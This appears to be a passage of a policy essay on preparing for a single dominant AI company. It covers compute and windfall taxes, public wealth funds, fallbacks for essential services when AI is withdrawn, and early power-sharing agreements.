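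OpenAI has itself proposed higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), The Decoder reports. *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the document also proposes safety nets that start automatically. For example, a legislature could pass a law now that starts payments if workers' share of national income falls below 50%. To stop the payments, the leader would have to persuade legislators to repeal an existing law, which is usually harder than blocking a new one.

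A tax on compute would also cover AI that the leader used only internally. If the leader ran ten million chips around the clock, a tax of $1 per chip-hour would raise about $88 billion a year. Raising $1 trillion would take more than $11 per chip-hour, well above what most AI chips now cost to rent. At today's prices, the tax would work better as a supplement than as the main source of revenue. Exempting the first 100,000 chips would keep the tax from holding back smaller rivals.

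Public ownership has attracted the most attention in 2026. *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* (Hill and Menke) describes a plan by OpenAI's Sam Altman for the largest AI companies to give the American government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders wants 50%, which *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) values at $7 trillion. Most Americans think AI firms should hand over half their stock, according to *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026).

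Altman's fund would sell its shares over time. Selling a tenth each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years if the shares gained 10% a year. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, whose investments now contribute more to the national budget than oil does. If a permanent fund paid out 4% a year, the shares in Altman's fund would give each American about $94 a year, and those in Sanders's about $820. A fund would need $25 trillion to pay out $1 trillion a year at that rate. Norway's fund holds $2.2 trillion, or roughly $390,000 for each Norwegian.

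A stake has one advantage over a fixed payment because its value grows with the leader. But the government would then profit from the dominance it was supposed to limit. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation. Cameron also objects that technology companies are very different from the industries behind most public wealth funds. For instance, an AI company, unlike an oilfield, can move its headquarters and best researchers to another country.

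Owning shares does not necessarily bring control. Carvalho gives an example in which one investor uses layers of 51% stakes to control companies worth $300 billion, with a right to only about 30% of their profits. If the public held non-voting shares in a leader, it could receive half of the profits and have no say in what the company did.

Universal capital would give assets directly to individuals. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* proposes a British fund that would pay into savings accounts for every young person. The money would come from charging properly for scarce grid connections, keeping a stake in companies that use public data or investment, and taxing monopoly profits. Mint's *Safety net cue* describes two smaller private offers from October 2026. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", and Elon Musk said he would give every American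 child one share in SpaceX.

If people live on government payments, the government gains power over them, a problem that Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. Individual share ownership would help, because the government would find it harder to take shares away from millions of owners than to cut a benefit. But people can sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to investors who went on to control large companies. Letting people spend the dividends but not sell the shares would prevent this, though it would leave them unable to raise cash in an emergency.

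Countries without a leading AI developer have no local company to take shares from. Malaysia is nevertheless studying an AI wealth fund, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*, though its government has not said who would pay for it. Malaysia already sets conditions for foreign investors. As part of a $15 billion investment, Google will spend 600 million ringgit on water supply and train 1,000 Malaysians in AI. Malaysia can make such demands as long as companies want its land and electricity.

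### Keeping essential services running

If the leader withdrew its AI and a country's hospitals and tax offices stopped working, money would not protect that country. Carvalho compares such a withdrawal to a national strike. Private companies already have some of this power. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

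Using more than one supplier helps only to the extent that they fail at different times. Suppose each of two AI services is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down only 0.01% of the time. If half of each service's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, both will be down about 0.5% of the time. Governments should therefore check which chips, clouds and models their suppliers use, and run some services on computers they control.

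Carvalho also wants democracies outside the United States to develop their own AI, much as Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons. He thinks America would benefit too, because an alliance with all its AI in one country would be easier to attack.

The last resort is to work without AI. When hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand. If the grid had been more automated, there might have been nobody who knew how to operate it manually.

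A fallback also needs enough capacity. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital each day, and it can treat all of them with AI but only 300 without it. After ten days without AI, 7,000 patients would be waiting. If the hospital could then treat 1,100 a day, clearing the backlog would take another 70 days. It could shorten the wait by training more staff in manual methods and treating urgent cases first.

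Regular practice would prevent some of the loss of skills that Carvalho fears. The US Naval Academy had dropped lessons in navigating by the stars but brought them back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. Hospitals and ministries could work without AI for a day every few months. They would lose some output each time, but would find out which tasks their staff could no longer do.

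Governments can also make infrastructure harder to attack by fixing software flaws, storing backups offline and keeping the controls of dams and power stations off the internet. Keeping spare equipment helps too, because a large electrical transformer can take years to arrive. A grid that can run without its network connection is less exposed to cyberattacks, so its operator has less need to keep buying the leader's latest AI for defence.

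Public bodies need their own experts to judge whether any of this works. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work cannot easily use the best publicly available AI. It recommends that governments change the rules that make this difficult, agree on confidentiality with the main developers and train staff now. Officials who used AI every day would be better at spotting when a model had become worse, but they would also come to depend on AI, which is another reason to practise working without it.

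### What has to happen early

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some opportunities will disappear before highly capable AI can help with them. For example, people could use AI of intermediate capability to seize power, and better AI would come too late if those people controlled it. Work that better AI will soon do faster, such as much of the work on new drugs, can wait.

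Power-sharing agreements between states also have to come early. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that America or China should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. A simple calculation shows how this changes as one side gets ahead. Suppose that a country values a share $s$ at $\sqrt{s}$, so four times as much power is worth only twice as much to it. If it has a chance $p$ of winning everything, it will prefer a guaranteed share only when

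$$\sqrt{s}>p \qquad\text{or}\qquad s>p^2$$

A party with a 20% chance of winning would accept any share above 4%. With a 90% chance, it would want more than 81%. It would reject an offer of 20% once its chance of winning passed about 45%. The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to sign a windfall clause or give up shares.

AI researchers would lose their bargaining power as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross agreed red lines. The threat would work only while the researchers were as hard to replace as OpenAI's staff were in 2023.

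Some preparations, such as negotiating institutions and treaties, can take years, and better AI might not speed them up much. Politicians and chief executives often stay in office for years, so voters and shareholders may already be choosing the people who will be in charge when AI becomes far more capable.

Societies therefore need to establish the basic claims early, including ownership stakes, the power to tax and rules about who can change them. They also need to prepare fallbacks early, because these require trained people and equipment. Tax rates, payment sizes and retraining programmes can wait, since nobody yet knows how much money there will be or which jobs will disappear. A law could set up a fund and its voting rules now and leave later legislators to decide how to spend the income.

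### Whether preparation would hold

A signed promise does little to bind a leader that can ignore the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that their clause probably could not by itself stop a company from deliberately breaking it. Taxes and shares have the same weakness because both depend on a state that can enforce them. These tools are most useful against a leader that is extremely rich but still has to obey the law.

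Early payments would help test whether a leading company will pay what it owes. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to owe small amounts as they approach windfall profits. If a company fought a small bill, the courts could still make it pay, and the dispute would warn everyone else. A public fund could also own things the company needed, such as power stations or land for data centres. The fund could withhold these if the company stopped paying, at least until the company built its own.

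Preparation could also make people more willing to accept a supercompetitor. A family of four that received $11,600 a year from the leader's profits might vote against breaking it up, and a government that relied on the same money might hesitate to regulate it. Spreading the fund's investments across many companies and industries would reduce this problem, because the payments would not depend on one company's dominance. Practising how to work without AI might have the opposite effect, since people who saw their hospital cope badly would have a reason to support limits on the leader.

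Several measures would be worthwhile even if no supercompetitor appeared. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Fallbacks and varied suppliers reduce the damage from such accidents. Stronger power grids also help against storms and ordinary criminals. Officials who understand AI can get better value from AI suppliers. Rules against shifting profits to tax havens would raise money from other multinationals too. A windfall clause would cost a company almost nothing if the windfall never came.

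Other measures are riskier. A government that bought AI shares at today's prices could lose a lot of money if the companies did worse than investors expect. A high compute tax could make useful AI more expensive, and a national model might be out of date before anyone needed it. Governments could limit these risks by accepting donated shares, starting the compute tax at a low rate, and adapting an open model before training their own.
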